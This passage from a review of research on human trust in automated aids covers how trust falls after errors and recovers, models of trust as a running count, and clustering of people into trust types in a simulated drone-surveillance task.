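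| | Trust before the error | Trust after the error | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| High expectations, all-or-none thinking | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| High expectations, no all-or-none thinking | 80 | 70 | 10 |
| Low expectations, all-or-none thinking | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Low expectations, no all-or-none thinking | 60 | 50 | 10 |

Only expectations affect trust before the error, and only all-or-none thinking affects how much trust is lost after it. A researcher who looked only at initial trust or only at the loss would therefore conclude that one of the two factors doesn't matter. The second and third users started 20 points apart and were 40 points apart after the error, although they watched the same aid make the same mistake.

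The first and last users both end with a rating of 50, but one has just lost a lot of confidence in the aid, while the other never had much, so they may need different kinds of help. Evidence that the aid is usually right could change the mind of someone who expected little from it. Someone who regards the aid as broken may first need to hear why a system can make an error and still be worth using.

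The example implies that all-or-none thinkers should report less trust than other people once they have seen errors. In *Trust in the Danger Zone*, Lin, Panganiban and colleagues (2022) studied a task in which people could notice such errors. They had 118 students complete the two scales and other measures of attitudes toward robots, then search a virtual town with a robot partner for threats to a motorcade. At each of 24 stops, the robot declared the scene safe or threatening and gave its reasons. Half the students read that it used physical evidence, such as traces of chemicals or a weapon-shaped X-ray image. The other half read that it inferred people's emotions and intentions from signs such as their breathing and posture. The attitudes measured beforehand were only weakly related to trust in the robot among students who read about physical evidence, but several were related to trust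 among those who read about emotions and intentions.

Nobody told the students whether the robot was right, but they could compare its assessment with what they saw. The robot called one scene safe despite broken windows, suspicious objects and people who looked ready to riot, and it reported a threat in another scene with few signs of danger. Students trusted the robot more when its assessment matched the visible signs, so they may have treated the mismatches as errors. However, Lin and colleagues averaged each student's ratings over the scenes before relating them to attitudes, so their analysis cannot show whether all-or-none thinkers lose trust as the scenes go on or distrust a robot from the beginning.

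The simulator studies are compatible with the example if participants had noticed few errors by the time they rated their trust. If they had noticed many, all-or-none thinking should have lowered their ratings, and the lack of a drop would count against the 2015 result. To settle this, a study would need to collect trust ratings from the same people immediately before and after an error they all noticed.

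High expectations may also make people less likely to notice errors. Merritt and colleagues asked their online respondents how often they would monitor an automated system in situations such as riding in a self-driving car while busy. People with higher expectations said they would monitor less (a correlation of −0.25), while all-or-none thinking had no significant relationship with intended monitoring (−0.09). The situations were imaginary, and Merritt and colleagues call for studies that track people's eyes or measure how long they take to spot a failure. But if people behave as they say they would, someone with both beliefs can go on trusting a faulty system for a long time, because they rarely look for errors and all-or-none thinking has no effect until they see one.

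### Do people expect machines to be perfect?

Recent work often treats the premise of the original hypothesis as settled. *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* states that people commonly assume a machine is perfect when they know nothing about its performance. It gives the example of ChatGPT, whose output many users trusted before it turned out to contain invented references. But the article also notes that these users stood to gain a lot from trusting the chatbot. A student with an essay due the next morning may accept its answers because they are convenient, without believing that the chatbot is never wrong.

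*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* suggests that the schema may explain why people often underestimate the reliability of an imperfect aid. On this account, they expect perfection and then give too much weight to the errors. But people who thought poorly of the aid from the start would also underestimate it. If an aid is right 85% of the time, a person might estimate 70% because a few errors ended her belief that it was perfect, or because she first guessed 60% and has only partly revised her guess. A low final estimate therefore cannot show that people began with high expectations.

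The 475 online respondents' answers suggest that most people do not hold the belief literally. The average score for high expectations was 2.65 on the five-point scale, slightly on the side of disagreement. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, about three in ten respondents scored above the midpoint of 3. The same people averaged 3.92 for propensity to trust machines, so they were generally willing to trust machines without regarding them as infallible. The wording accounts for some of this difference, because a person who thinks automation is right 98% of the time should disagree that it can "always" be counted on.

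The original hypothesis also compares machines with people, which a questionnaire about machines alone cannot test. In *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, Rieger, Kugler and colleagues (2023) ran an online experiment in which participants did a simulated medical X-ray task with support. They told participants that the support came from an artificial intelligence, a human expert or a human novice, depending on the group. For all participants, the support was perfect at first, then contained errors, and then was perfect again.

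Participants trusted the expert most, the AI less and the novice least, and ranked their reliability in the same order. The researchers take this as strong evidence of an "imperfect automation schema", in which people expect an AI to perform worse than a competent human.

The ranking also shows how much the result depends on which human the AI is compared with. An experiment that compared the AI only with a novice would have found that people trust the machine more, as the perfect automation schema predicts, while one that compared it only with an expert would have found that they trust it less. A person deciding whether to accept a machine's advice may have either comparison in mind, depending on who would otherwise do the job. The finding may also be specific to medical AI, because many people know what a good doctor can do but have little experience with the machine. They may judge other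 kinds of automation, such as a smoke detector, differently.

Trust rose while the support was perfect, fell when errors appeared and recovered when they stopped, and participants' behaviour followed the same pattern. The researchers found no difference in how readily people forgave the AI, the expert and the novice, whereas the original hypothesis predicts that people would forgive the AI less readily. But equal averages do not rule out differences between individuals. Some participants may have judged the AI much more harshly than others did, as the work on all-or-none thinking would suggest.

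Alarcon's report gives the opposite result for humans and machines. After a breach of trust, robot partners lost more perceived trustworthiness than human partners did, but this depended on the kind of breach. Failures of ability had a much stronger effect than failures of integrity or benevolence. The type of failure may help to explain why people lost more trust in the human in one experiment. It cannot explain all the differences between studies, because Rieger and colleagues found that people forgave humans and machines equally for errors in an X-ray task, which are also failures of ability.

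### Biased shortlists from a colleague or a machine

Langer and colleagues studied a failure of fairness in an online experiment. Participants played a personnel manager at a large insurance company that wanted to promote customer satisfaction, innovation and diversity. In each of 12 rounds, they received a shortlist of six to eight applicants, supposedly selected by either a colleague or an automated system. The shortlists in rounds five to eight consisted mostly of men. Before round nine, participants read an apology which said that the applicant pool had contained about as many women as men, and that the problem had been solved.

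At the start, participants trusted the colleague more than the automated system. After the biased shortlists, their trust in the colleague fell further, although the researchers had expected the opposite. After the apology, trust in the colleague also recovered more, as the researchers had predicted.

Low initial trust may be part of the reason, since it leaves people with less trust to lose, but the detailed ratings suggest that it isn't the full explanation. Participants at first rated the automated system lower than the colleague on ability but higher on integrity, which included whether it made unbiased decisions. Although the system's integrity rating started higher, it fell less than the colleague's. Langer and colleagues had considered in advance that bias in a human might outrage people more because they don't believe that a machine actively discriminates. Participants may have attributed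 the colleague's shortlist to prejudice and the system's to a technical fault.

The experiment also directly tested whether people react differently to machines because they expect perfection from them. Half the participants read at the start that the colleague or system usually did good work but could always make errors. If the explanation is right, this notice should make reactions to the machine more like reactions to the human. Instead, some of the differences between the two were stronger among people who had received it. The researchers had excluded 44 people who misremembered whether they had read the notice, and 30 who misremembered whether their adviser was a human or a machine. The result is fragile because most findings involving the notice were no longer significant when the analysis included these people, while the other findings remained largely stable. The final sample of 121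 consisted almost entirely of psychology students, few of whom had ever selected applicants.

Participants' decisions differed much less than their trust. The table shows how often they accepted a shortlist.

| | From the colleague | From the automated system |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds 1–4, before the bias | 73% | 69% |
| Rounds 5–8, mostly men | 27% | 28% |
| Rounds 9–12, after the apology | 73% | 69% |

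Trust in the colleague fell further than trust in the machine, but participants rejected the biased shortlists about equally often whichever had produced them. They could judge the shortlists without relying on trust, because they could see from the photographs that a shortlist was mostly male and could look up the share of women in the applicant pool. Attitudes have little effect on decisions when a fault is this easy to see, as with a pistol in plain view in a luggage image.

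## A memory test with 40 recommendations: how much one failure counts

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes an early experiment that collected trust ratings just before and just after each error. In 1992, Lee (who later wrote the review with See) and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater. They could control each one by hand or leave it on automatic. Participants completed 60 trials over three days and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. A pump failed to respond accurately on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and fell steeply after both faults.

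Lee and Moray derived a formula from the ratings, in which trust on each trial depended on trust on the previous trial, the plant's output and whether a pump had failed. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, a dissertation on four experiments with a similar simulated plant, also tracked operators' self-confidence and their choices between automatic and manual control.

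With only two faults in 60 trials, it is hard to tell whether a failure damages trust so much because it is a failure or because it is rare. Yang and colleagues used an aid that failed more often, up to 12 times in 40 recommendations.

### Six combinations of right and wrong answers

The 75 participants, with an average age of 23, first looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each. They spent the next four minutes writing down what they knew about four famous people, which made the pictures harder to remember. In each of 40 trials, they then saw one picture from the set beside a new one and chose the one they remembered. An aid then recommended the left or the right picture, and they gave a final answer.

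The screen showed whether the final answer was correct. Because there were only two pictures to choose from, participants could work out whether the aid had been right. They then marked their trust in the aid on a line, and the researchers converted the mark to a score from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Participants knew that it was imperfect but not how often it failed.

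The table shows the average change in trust from one trial to the next. The standard deviation measures how much participants differed.

| First answer | Recommendation | Final answer | Change in trust | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 | 1.0 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 | 1.3 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 | 1.7 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 | 4.4 |
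| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 | 4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 | 4.6 |

In the two other possible combinations, a person abandons an answer that the aid has just confirmed. Hardly anyone did this, so the researchers left these combinations out.

To compare failures with successes fairly, Yang and colleagues held the person's own answers constant. When both of the person's answers were right, a wrong recommendation lowered trust by 3.7 points and a right one raised it by 1.2. When both were wrong, the figures were 4.2 and 1.6. One failure therefore cancelled roughly three successes. This negativity bias appeared even though failures were fairly common.

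People's reactions to failures varied far more than their reactions to successes. After a failure, the standard deviation was about as large as the average fall, so some participants' ratings must have fallen by much more than five points and others' by almost nothing. Part of this spread is due to chance. Even in the group with the least reliable aid, each person saw only 12 failures, divided among three rows of the table, so many individual averages are based on a few ratings.

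The aid's overall reliability did not significantly affect the size of these changes, but it did affect the final level of trust. After the last trial, average trust was 57 in the 70% group, 74 in the 80% group and 82 in the 90% group. Yang and colleagues conclude that people end up trusting a less reliable aid less because they see it fail more often.

Participants' propensity to trust machines showed a similar pattern. People whose propensity score was ten points higher at the start finished with about 4.5 points more trust in the aid, after allowing for the aid's reliability. But propensity did not significantly affect the size of individual changes in trust. Trusting people seem to have trusted the aid more throughout, without being more forgiving of each failure. The test took most participants about nine minutes, so this does not contradict Drzakowski's finding that the influence of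 disposition faded within 20 minutes.

### When the same failure costs more

Yang and colleagues also asked whether trust depends on things other than the aid's performance. They imagine two patients with the same symptoms whom a clinical system wrongly classes as low-risk. One insists on an examination anyway, and doctors find growths and remove them in time. The other goes home and develops cancer. The system made the same mistake both times, but the second patient will probably think worse of it. This tendency to judge the same decision more harshly when it ends badly is called outcome bias.

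In the memory test, some people answered correctly at first and then received a wrong recommendation. Those who kept their answer lost 3.7 points of trust, while those who switched to the wrong picture lost 5.0, a statistically significant difference. After correct recommendations, the change in trust did not differ significantly by final outcome (1.9 points against 1.6). The researchers suggest that people protect their self-esteem by giving the aid too little credit when it corrects their mistake.

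Whether the larger loss of trust is a bias is debatable. Participants who started with the right answer and finished with the wrong one had always followed the aid, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a bad outcome from the effect of acting on bad advice. Participants were probably also more likely to follow the aid when they trusted it more, so they had more trust to lose. Still, in everyday use, someone who catches an aid's errors in time will tend to think better of it than someone who doesn't, even though both have seen the same errors.

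The contrast effect is a shift in judgement caused by something a person has just seen or sees at the same time. For example, an average job applicant looks better after two weak ones. In the memory test, the participants' own answers provided the contrast. A correct recommendation raised trust more when participants had been wrong on their own (1.9 points) than when they had been right (1.2). When the final answer was wrong, a failure lowered trust by 5.0 points if participants had been right on their own and by 4.2 if they had been wrong. The difference after failures was marginally significant (p = 0.07), so it may be due to chance.

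There is a sensible reason for this, although Yang and colleagues count it as irrational too. If a participant recognised a picture without help, it was probably an easy one, and an aid that fails on easy pictures is more worrying than one that fails on hard ones. Likewise, the aid's success is more impressive on a picture that she got wrong.

The contrast effect also suggests that trust and self-confidence are connected, though researchers often treat them as independent influences on how much people depend on an aid. If an aid's failures reduce trust more when people are right without its help, skilled people will lose trust faster than unskilled people who use the same aid.

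### Trust as a running count

Trust cannot keep changing by the same amount after every success or failure. If each success added about 1.5 points and each failure subtracted about 4.3, then 36 successes and 4 failures would raise trust by about 37 points, and anyone who started above 63 would exceed the top of the scale. The changes must therefore get smaller as trust approaches the limit.

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, proposed a model that has this property. It describes a person's trust with a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over the values from 0 to 1. Two numbers, α and β, determine its shape, and the predicted trust is its mean:

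Trust = α ÷ (α + β)

After each success, α grows by wˢ, and after each failure, β grows by wᶠ. (The superscripts are labels for success and failure, not exponents.) *TIP* (2023), which extends the model to teams of several people and robots, interprets α and β as a person's accumulated good and bad experiences, and the starting values of α and β as experiences from before the first use.

The model can show why two people react differently to the same failure. Three hypothetical operators each start with a trust of 0.80 in an aid and give a success a weight of 1. The reactive operator starts with α = 8 and β = 2 and gives a failure a weight of 2. The lenient operator starts with the same α and β but gives a failure a weight of 0.5. The experienced operator starts with α = 40 and β = 10 and gives a failure a weight of 2.

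| | Trust after one failure | Successes needed to return to 0.80 | Trust after long use of an aid that is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive operator | 8 ÷ 12 = 0.67 | 8 | 0.67 |
| Lenient operator | 8 ÷ 10.5 = 0.76 | 2 | 0.89 |
| Experienced operator | 40 ÷ 52 = 0.77 | 8 | 0.67 |

A researcher who took only one rating, after the failure, would see almost no difference between the lenient operator and the experienced one, even though their trust barely changes for different reasons. The lenient operator discounts failures, while the experienced operator gives the failure full weight but has much more earlier experience to weigh against it. The two also recover at different speeds and respond differently to a success. If both start with trust at 0.80, one success raises the lenient operator's trust by 1.8 points out of 100 and the experienced operator's by 0.4.

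The difference becomes important if the aid gets worse. Suppose an update makes it wrong half the time. After 20 recommendations, trust is 0.45 for the reactive operator, 0.63 for the experienced one and 0.72 for the lenient one. The experienced operator's trust keeps falling toward 0.33, while the lenient operator's never drops below 0.67. Telling the experienced operator that the aid has changed and its old record no longer applies might help. The lenient operator would need a reason to take failures more seriously.

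Discounting failures in this way is like blaming every miss in luggage screening on a strange bag. All-or-none thinking would correspond to a very large wᶠ. With a weight of 30, a single failure would lower trust from 0.80 to 0.20, and restoring it to 0.80 would take 120 successes.

Inattention can have the same effect as leniency. An operator who gives failures and successes equal weight but notices only half of the failures will, on average, end up with the same trust as the lenient operator. Participants in the memory test probably missed few failures, because they received feedback after every trial.

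The size of the reaction also depends on how early a failure comes. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), participants watched a robot in two construction tasks with only a few steps each. One failure lowered average trust by about 20 points in each task, several times the loss in the memory test. When the robot apologised with a sad face, it regained 44% of the lost trust in one task and 38% in the other. The studies differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but the model predicts a larger fall when people have little experience before a failure. Participants' ratings also varied most around the two failures, as in the memory test.

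### How much of the negativity bias is a bias?

In Guo and Yang's model, a failure can lower trust by more than a success raises it, even if both have the same weight. For example, an operator with α = 8 and β = 2 has a trust of 0.80. If she gives successes and failures a weight of 1 each, a success raises her trust to 9 ÷ 11 = 0.82, while a failure lowers it to 8 ÷ 11 = 0.73. The fall is four times the rise because she already expects the aid to succeed, so she learns little from a success.

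If people give successes and failures equal weight, the ratio of the fall in trust after a failure to the rise after a success is trust divided by 1 minus trust. At a trust level of 0.75, a failure lowers trust three times as much as a success raises it. Participants in the memory test finished with an average trust of about 71 out of 100, and a failure lowered their trust roughly three times as much as a success raised it. Most of this asymmetry could therefore appear even in people who weight successes and failures equally.

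There is other evidence that failures get extra weight. When Guo and Yang fitted the model to the ratings of 39 people who worked with simulated drones, wᶠ was generally larger than wˢ. The final ratings in the memory test point the same way. If an aid succeeds with a constant probability r, the model predicts that trust will settle at this level:

r × wˢ ÷ (r × wˢ + (1 − r) × wᶠ)

If successes and failures have equal weight, this equals r, the aid's actual reliability. But the three groups' trust ratings ended at 57, 74 and 82, with aids that were right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time. To produce those ratings, a failure would need 1.4 to 2 times the weight of a success. This is a rough estimate, since it assumes that trust had settled after 40 trials and that a rating of 74 means a belief that the aid is right 74% of the time. That is still a real bias, but a smaller one than the three-to-one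 ratio suggests.

Trust can still grow despite a bias of this size. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), which had no human participants, gave each failure 1.5 times the impact of a success. When the robot was right 90% of the time, the total trust lost over a run was only 13% of the total gained, because failures were rare.

Dependence can also be slow to recover. In a 2024 study by Love, Gronau and colleagues, *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, 89 people estimated the proportion of blue and orange in a display, saw a recommendation and then gave a second estimate. The researchers measured how far each person moved toward the recommendation. If someone first estimates 50%, sees a recommendation of 56% and changes her answer to 53%, she has moved half the distance, so the advice has a weight of 0.5.

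The average weight was 0.57 while the recommendations were accurate, fell to 0.32 when they became poor, and rose only to 0.46 when they were accurate again. Participants' unaided estimates had improved by then, so they needed the advice a little less. But their second estimates were worse than in the first phase, which suggests that they were using good advice too little.

According to Love and colleagues' explanation, losing trust quickly and regaining it slowly can be a reasonable response to the evidence, and doesn't require any special sensitivity to bad news. Someone who thinks an aid is precise has good reason to doubt this after one wild recommendation, but someone who thinks it is erratic learns little from one accurate recommendation, because even an erratic aid is sometimes close to the truth.

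### Do people average everything they have seen?

If successes and failures have the same weight, Guo and Yang's model becomes a simple average of a person's starting belief and everything they have seen since. This averaging account is attractive because it assumes so little: people keep a rough tally and report the proportion of successes. (The "simple averaging" in the title of the article by Love and colleagues is something else, a compromise between a person's own estimate and the machine's.)

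Guo and Yang tested the fuller version of their model by predicting each person's trust from the aid's record, that person's first ten ratings, an occasional later rating and the data of the other 38 participants. Its predictions were typically off by about 7 points out of 100, compared with 10 for a version of Lee and Moray's formula and 14 for another model. The comparison was not entirely even, because Guo and Yang had removed information about what people did, such as when they took over from the machine, from both of the other models. Their own model also fitted some people badly, and they sorted the participants into three patterns of trust.

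Both the simple average and Guo and Yang's version ignore the order of events, so an error on the third trial affects the final level of trust as much as one on the 93rd. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* tested this assumption with data from 240 people who had classified ships on a map with the help of an automated aid. After each of 120 or 160 recommendations, participants learned whether the aid had been right and estimated the probability that its next recommendation would be correct. In seven of the eight conditions, the aid's reliability changed during the task without warning.

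The main alternative to the average was the delta rule, which gives more weight to recent events. After each recommendation, a person moves their estimate part of the way toward the latest outcome, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0:

New estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (outcome − old estimate)

With a learning rate of 0.1, the delta rule lowers an estimate of 0.80 to 0.72 after a failure and raises it to 0.82 after a success. The fall is again four times the rise, so an asymmetry at high levels of trust cannot show whether trust follows the delta rule or a simple average. The two differ in that a simple average weights all errors equally, while under the delta rule an error's influence shrinks by a tenth with each further recommendation.

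The researchers also tested a version in which a person keeps two estimates, one that updates slowly and one that updates quickly. The person normally reports the slow estimate. If the two differ too much, the person takes this as a sign that something has changed and reports the fast one. This version gave the best overall account in seven of the eight conditions.

An example with the average settings from the condition with constant reliability shows how the model differs from a tally. The slow learning rate is 0.01, the fast one is 0.44, and the person reports the fast estimate instead of the slow one when the two differ by more than 0.31. Suppose both estimates start at 0.80. A failure lowers the slow estimate only to 0.79 but the fast one to 0.45, so the person reports 0.45. One success raises the fast estimate to 0.69, which is close enough to the slow one that the person goes back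 to reporting the slow estimate, 0.79. The operators in the earlier example needed between two and eight successes to recover from a much smaller fall.

The simple average did poorly. For 83% of participants, one of the models was clearly best, but the average was best for at most 9% of these participants in any condition. It was best for only 4% even when the aid's reliability never changed, so the sudden changes in the other conditions cannot be the only reason it did poorly. The test did not include separate weights for successes and failures, so it did not directly test Guo and Yang's model, but separate weights would not make recent events count more than old ones. The researchers also asked about reliability, which is narrower than trust, and people's trust may be steadier than their guess about the next recommendation.

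No single account fitted everyone. Depending on the condition, one of the two delta rules best described between 26% and 61% of the participants with a clear result. Another 9% to 37% seemed to keep their estimate until the evidence showed it was wrong, and then change it in one step. The latest outcome had little effect on these people, but they did learn over longer periods. A further 7% to 47% were best described as not updating their estimate at all, and some of them may not have been trying to.

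Someone might hardly react to a failure for at least two reasons besides discounting it or having a firm earlier belief. They may be waiting for more evidence before making a large change, or they may not be keeping track of the aid's performance. In either case, they would give nearly the same rating before and after an error, so researchers would need to observe a longer run of failures to distinguish the two.

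Experiments that vary how long people use an aid could help decide between these accounts. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) examines how well people estimate an aid's reliability when their exposure to it and the salience of its errors vary. In Guo and Yang's model, a failure lowers trust less after 200 recommendations than after 20. Under a delta rule with a fixed learning rate, a failure lowers trust by the same amount at both points if trust is equally high. Salience should matter in both accounts because people cannot learn from errors they do not notice.

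## Drone surveillance: three patterns of trust and the people who show them

In Guo and Yang's drone study, some participants' trust swung in ways the researchers' model could not predict, and four others almost always reported very low trust. Guo and Yang therefore divided the 39 participants into three types. Hyesun Chung and X. Jessie Yang later looked for the same types among 130 people. They measured 28 personal traits beforehand and recorded whether participants checked the system's messages, so they could examine which traits go with each type and whether the types behave differently.

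Each participant did two tasks at once for 100 trials over about half an hour. *Individual Characteristics and Operator Dependence Behaviors in Human-Automation Interaction* (Hidalgo, Schuler and Yang, 2024) describes the same kind of double task in detail. Participants use a joystick to keep a drifting green circle on a cross-hair. They must also decide whether any of four photographs shows a person, who counts as a threat. They can see only one of the two displays at a time, so they lose tracking points when they look at the photographs.

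In Chung and Yang's version, an automatic detector announced "Danger" or "Clear" on every trial. Participants could act on the message immediately or first switch displays to look at the photographs. They rated their trust in the detector after each trial.

### Rare threats and common threats

Participants worked with one of five versions of the detector, which were right in 62% to 70% of the trials. Messages from the least and most accurate versions meant very different things, despite the small difference in accuracy.

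| | Detector right 62% of the time | Detector right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with a threat | 10 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| "Danger" messages that were right | 8 of 44 (18%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| "Clear" messages that were right | 54 of 56 (96%) | 30 of 40 (75%) |
| Threats the detector found | 8 of 10 (80%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| Harmless trials it flagged | 36 of 90 (40%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |

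The detector distinguished threats from harmless scenes equally well in both groups. Its overall reliability was higher in the 70% group only because it recognised threats more accurately than harmless scenes, and threats were more common in that group. Yet a "Clear" message was wrong one time in four in the 70% group and one time in 28 in the 62% group.

A well-calibrated person in the 62% group would trust the detector's "Clear" messages more than its "Danger" messages. They would accept "Clear" without looking at the photographs. They would look after "Danger", because it raises the chance of a threat from 10% to 18%, but they would not report a threat on that message alone. If they had no time to look, they would do better not to report a threat, unless missing one did more than 4.5 times as much harm as a false report. In the 70% group, the same person would act on either message if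 they could not check it, and would check both if mistakes would do serious harm.

A single trust rating cannot show how much someone trusts alerts and "Clear" messages separately. Someone in the 62% group who rates their trust at 62 out of 100 matches the detector's overall reliability, but overrates its alerts by 44 points and underrates its "Clear" messages by 34. People may also find it hard to judge the two separately. In Wiczorek and colleagues' experiment with red and green lights, frequent false alarms led students to ignore accurate green lights too.

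The scoring made the difference between the groups even larger. Hidalgo and colleagues awarded up to 10 points per trial for tracking and 5 for detection, with no detection points after a miss or a false alarm. Chung and Yang's maximum scores of 1,000 and 500 suggest that they used the same rules. If so, a participant who never reported a threat and never looked at a photograph could have earned 450 of the 500 detection points in the 62% group, but 250 in the 70% group.

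### Sorting people by their trust ratings

Chung and Yang sorted participants by two features of their ratings. The first was the average logarithm of a person's trust, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. Logarithms magnify differences near zero, so a fall from 0.10 to 0.05 counts as much as a fall from 0.90 to 0.45. The second was the typical gap between a person's ratings and the predictions of the Beta model, which treats trust as a running count of successes and failures.

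These two numbers make each person a point on a graph. K-means clustering then divides the points into k groups, where the researcher chooses k. It starts with k centres, assigns every point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its points, and repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing. Chung and Yang chose three groups by the "elbow rule", which means adding groups until one more hardly reduces the differences within groups.

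The table shows the results. The trust ratings are calculated from the average logarithms, on the assumption that these are natural logarithms.

| | Bayesian decision makers | Disbelievers | Oscillators |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91 | 25 | 14 |
| Typical trust rating (0–100) | 57 | 12 | 38 |
| Typical error of the model's predictions, in points | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Followed the detector without checking | 42% | 18% | 40% |
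| Checked the photographs | 51% | 78% | 54% |
| Tracking score (of 1,000) | 695 | 562 | 712 |
| Detection score (of 500) | 387 | 402 | 375 |

Bayesian decision makers, the largest group, had fairly high trust that changed in small steps as the detector succeeded or failed. Disbelievers' trust stayed low throughout, and oscillators' trust rose and fell sharply. The term "Bayesian" comes from Bayes' rule for revising beliefs from evidence, but here it means only that the model predicted these people's ratings well and that their trust was not very low, not that they judged the detector correctly.

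Neither feature measures how far trust falls after an error. Someone who loses the same large amount of trust after each failure could count as a Bayesian decision maker if the model can reproduce the pattern. The groups therefore don't identify who gives up on a system after a mistake.

The fitted models suggest that most of the difference between disbelievers and Bayesian decision makers, the largest group, existed before the first error. With the disbelievers' average settings, trust would start at about 18 out of 100 and fall to 15 after 66 successes and 34 failures. With the Bayesian decision makers' average settings, it would rise from 64 to 66. Disbelievers did give failures far more weight than successes, while Bayesian decision makers gave them slightly less. But the disbelievers' trust started so low that it could not fall much further, so the extra weight on failures hardly shows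 in their ratings. Individuals may differ a lot from these averages, and the model infers the starting values from ratings that people gave after the first trial.

### Types or differences of degree?

K-means always produces as many groups as the researcher specifies. Set to three, it would divide adults into short, medium and tall, although height has no natural gaps. Guo and Yang also chose their features after looking at the trust curves, and they picked the average logarithm because it separates people who report almost no trust. Chung and Yang reused both features and found similar groups in new people, which is better evidence than the original finding but still does not show that there are gaps between the groups.

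The five versions of the detector produced similar proportions of each type, but this is weak evidence that the types are properties of people and not responses to the detector. Chung and Yang sorted participants separately within each version, so a disbeliever is someone with low trust compared with others who used the same version. The proportions could stay similar even if one version made everyone less trusting. With an average of 26 people per version and only 14 oscillators in all, the comparison could also have missed a real difference.

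Oscillators may be more regular than their name implies. If a person's trust depends mainly on the last one or two outcomes, as in some of the delta-rule models, their ratings will fluctuate, and a model that counts all outcomes equally cannot fit them. Or some oscillators may have rated the latest message rather than the detector. In the 62% group, a person could reasonably give a high rating after "Clear" and a low one after "Danger".

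Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022), in *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, had already found the three patterns in a different task. Forty-five people guided a soldier through 100 houses. At each house, a drone recommended either going straight in or first sending an armoured robot, which took about 10 seconds but protected the soldier if there was a threat. Because the choice involved a trade-off between time and safety, the researchers counted a recommendation as a success if following it earned a better immediate result than ignoring it. Oscillators were more frustrated at the end than Bayesian decision makers. All of these studies come from Yang's research group and use the same two features, so their findings are less independent than they may appear.

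Other methods have produced two groups instead of three. *On Modeling Human Trust in Automation* (2020) divided participants in a reconnaissance task into "followers", who had a high propensity to trust automation, and "preservers", who had a low one. In *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021), Liu, Akash and colleagues found a "confident" group of 102 people and a "skeptical" group of 36.

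Liu and colleagues examine reactions to errors more directly, because their 12 features include the change in trust after an error. Participants watched a recorded drive in a simulated automated car through ten intersections, rated their trust after each one and could press a key to show that they wanted to take over. At some intersections, the car braked hard less than 25 metres from the stop line instead of slowing smoothly from more than 60 metres away. Skeptical participants trusted the car less at the start, lost trust faster after late braking and trusted it less during the recovery.

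The two groups differed significantly on all 12 features, as expected, because Liu and colleagues had used those features to form the groups. They also tested the groups by predicting people's trust with one model for each group, which reduced the squared error by about 30% compared with a single model for everyone. Dividing people by age, gender or driving style helped much less. This test also favours the trust groups, because the researchers assigned people to them using ratings from the whole drive, including the ratings they then predicted. The study did not test whether a car could identify a skeptical driver from the first few intersections, as it would have to in practice.

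All of these studies divide people into high and low trust, but oscillators appear only when researchers include a measure of how erratic the ratings are. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) also used three groups, and its largest prediction errors were smaller when each group had its own model than when one model covered the whole population. Such groups can be useful for prediction even if people differ only by degree.

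### How the groups used the detector

Chung and Yang's disbelievers were less likely than the others to follow the detector without checking, and they looked at the photographs on 78% of the trials. In this case, the people who said they did not trust the detector also depended on it less.

Disbelievers gained little from their extra checking. They scored 133 points lower than Bayesian decision makers on tracking and only 14 points higher on detection, and the difference in detection was not statistically significant. If checking caused the entire tracking loss, each additional look lowered the tracking score by about 5 points and raised the detection score by half a point. Disbelievers may also have been worse at tracking, so the loss from each look could be smaller.

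Disbelievers were partly right to distrust the detector, since most of the 44 alerts in the 62% group were false. But someone in that group who checked 78 messages must have checked at least 34 of the 56 "Clear" messages, only two of which were wrong. Because so few "Clear" messages were wrong, following the detector without checking is not necessarily over-reliance. A person in the 62% group who checked every alert and accepted every "Clear" message unchecked would have a blind-following rate of 56%, higher than the average of any of the three types, but would miss only two threats because of the detector.

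Trust and dependence are less closely linked in oscillators. Their typical trust was about 19 points lower than that of Bayesian decision makers, and their ratings were much less stable, yet they followed and checked the detector about as often. Their behaviour may have changed with their trust from trial to trial, with the changes averaging out over the session. Or they may have kept to a routine, such as checking every other message, regardless of their ratings. Rates for the whole session can't separate these explanations, but comparing each rating with the person's next decision could.

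Disbelievers also reported more confidence in their own performance than Bayesian decision makers (5.1 against 4.1 on a seven-point scale). This fits Lee and See's account, in which people who trust themselves and doubt the machine prefer to do the work by hand. Chung and Yang asked about confidence only at the end, so disbelievers may have become more confident because they had done more of the detection themselves.

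### Seven traits

Before the experiment, participants answered questionnaires on culture, mood, personality, decision-making, attitudes toward automation and other subjects. The three groups differed on seven of the 28 traits the questionnaires measured. The p-value is the probability of differences at least this large if the groups did not really differ.

| Trait | Bayesian decision makers | Disbelievers | Oscillators | p |
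|---|---|---|---|---|
| High expectations of automation (of 5) | 1.88 | 1.55 | 2.14 | 0.008 |
| Performance expectancy (of 7) | 5.73 | 5.24 | 6.07 | 0.01 |
| Positive affect (of 5) | 2.80 | 2.75 | 3.37 | 0.019 |
| Masculinity (of 5) | 1.81 | 1.68 | 2.38 | 0.02 |
| Intellect (of 5) | 3.77 | 3.57 | 4.23 | 0.029 |
| Neuroticism (of 5) | 2.67 | 3.09 | 2.61 | 0.046 |
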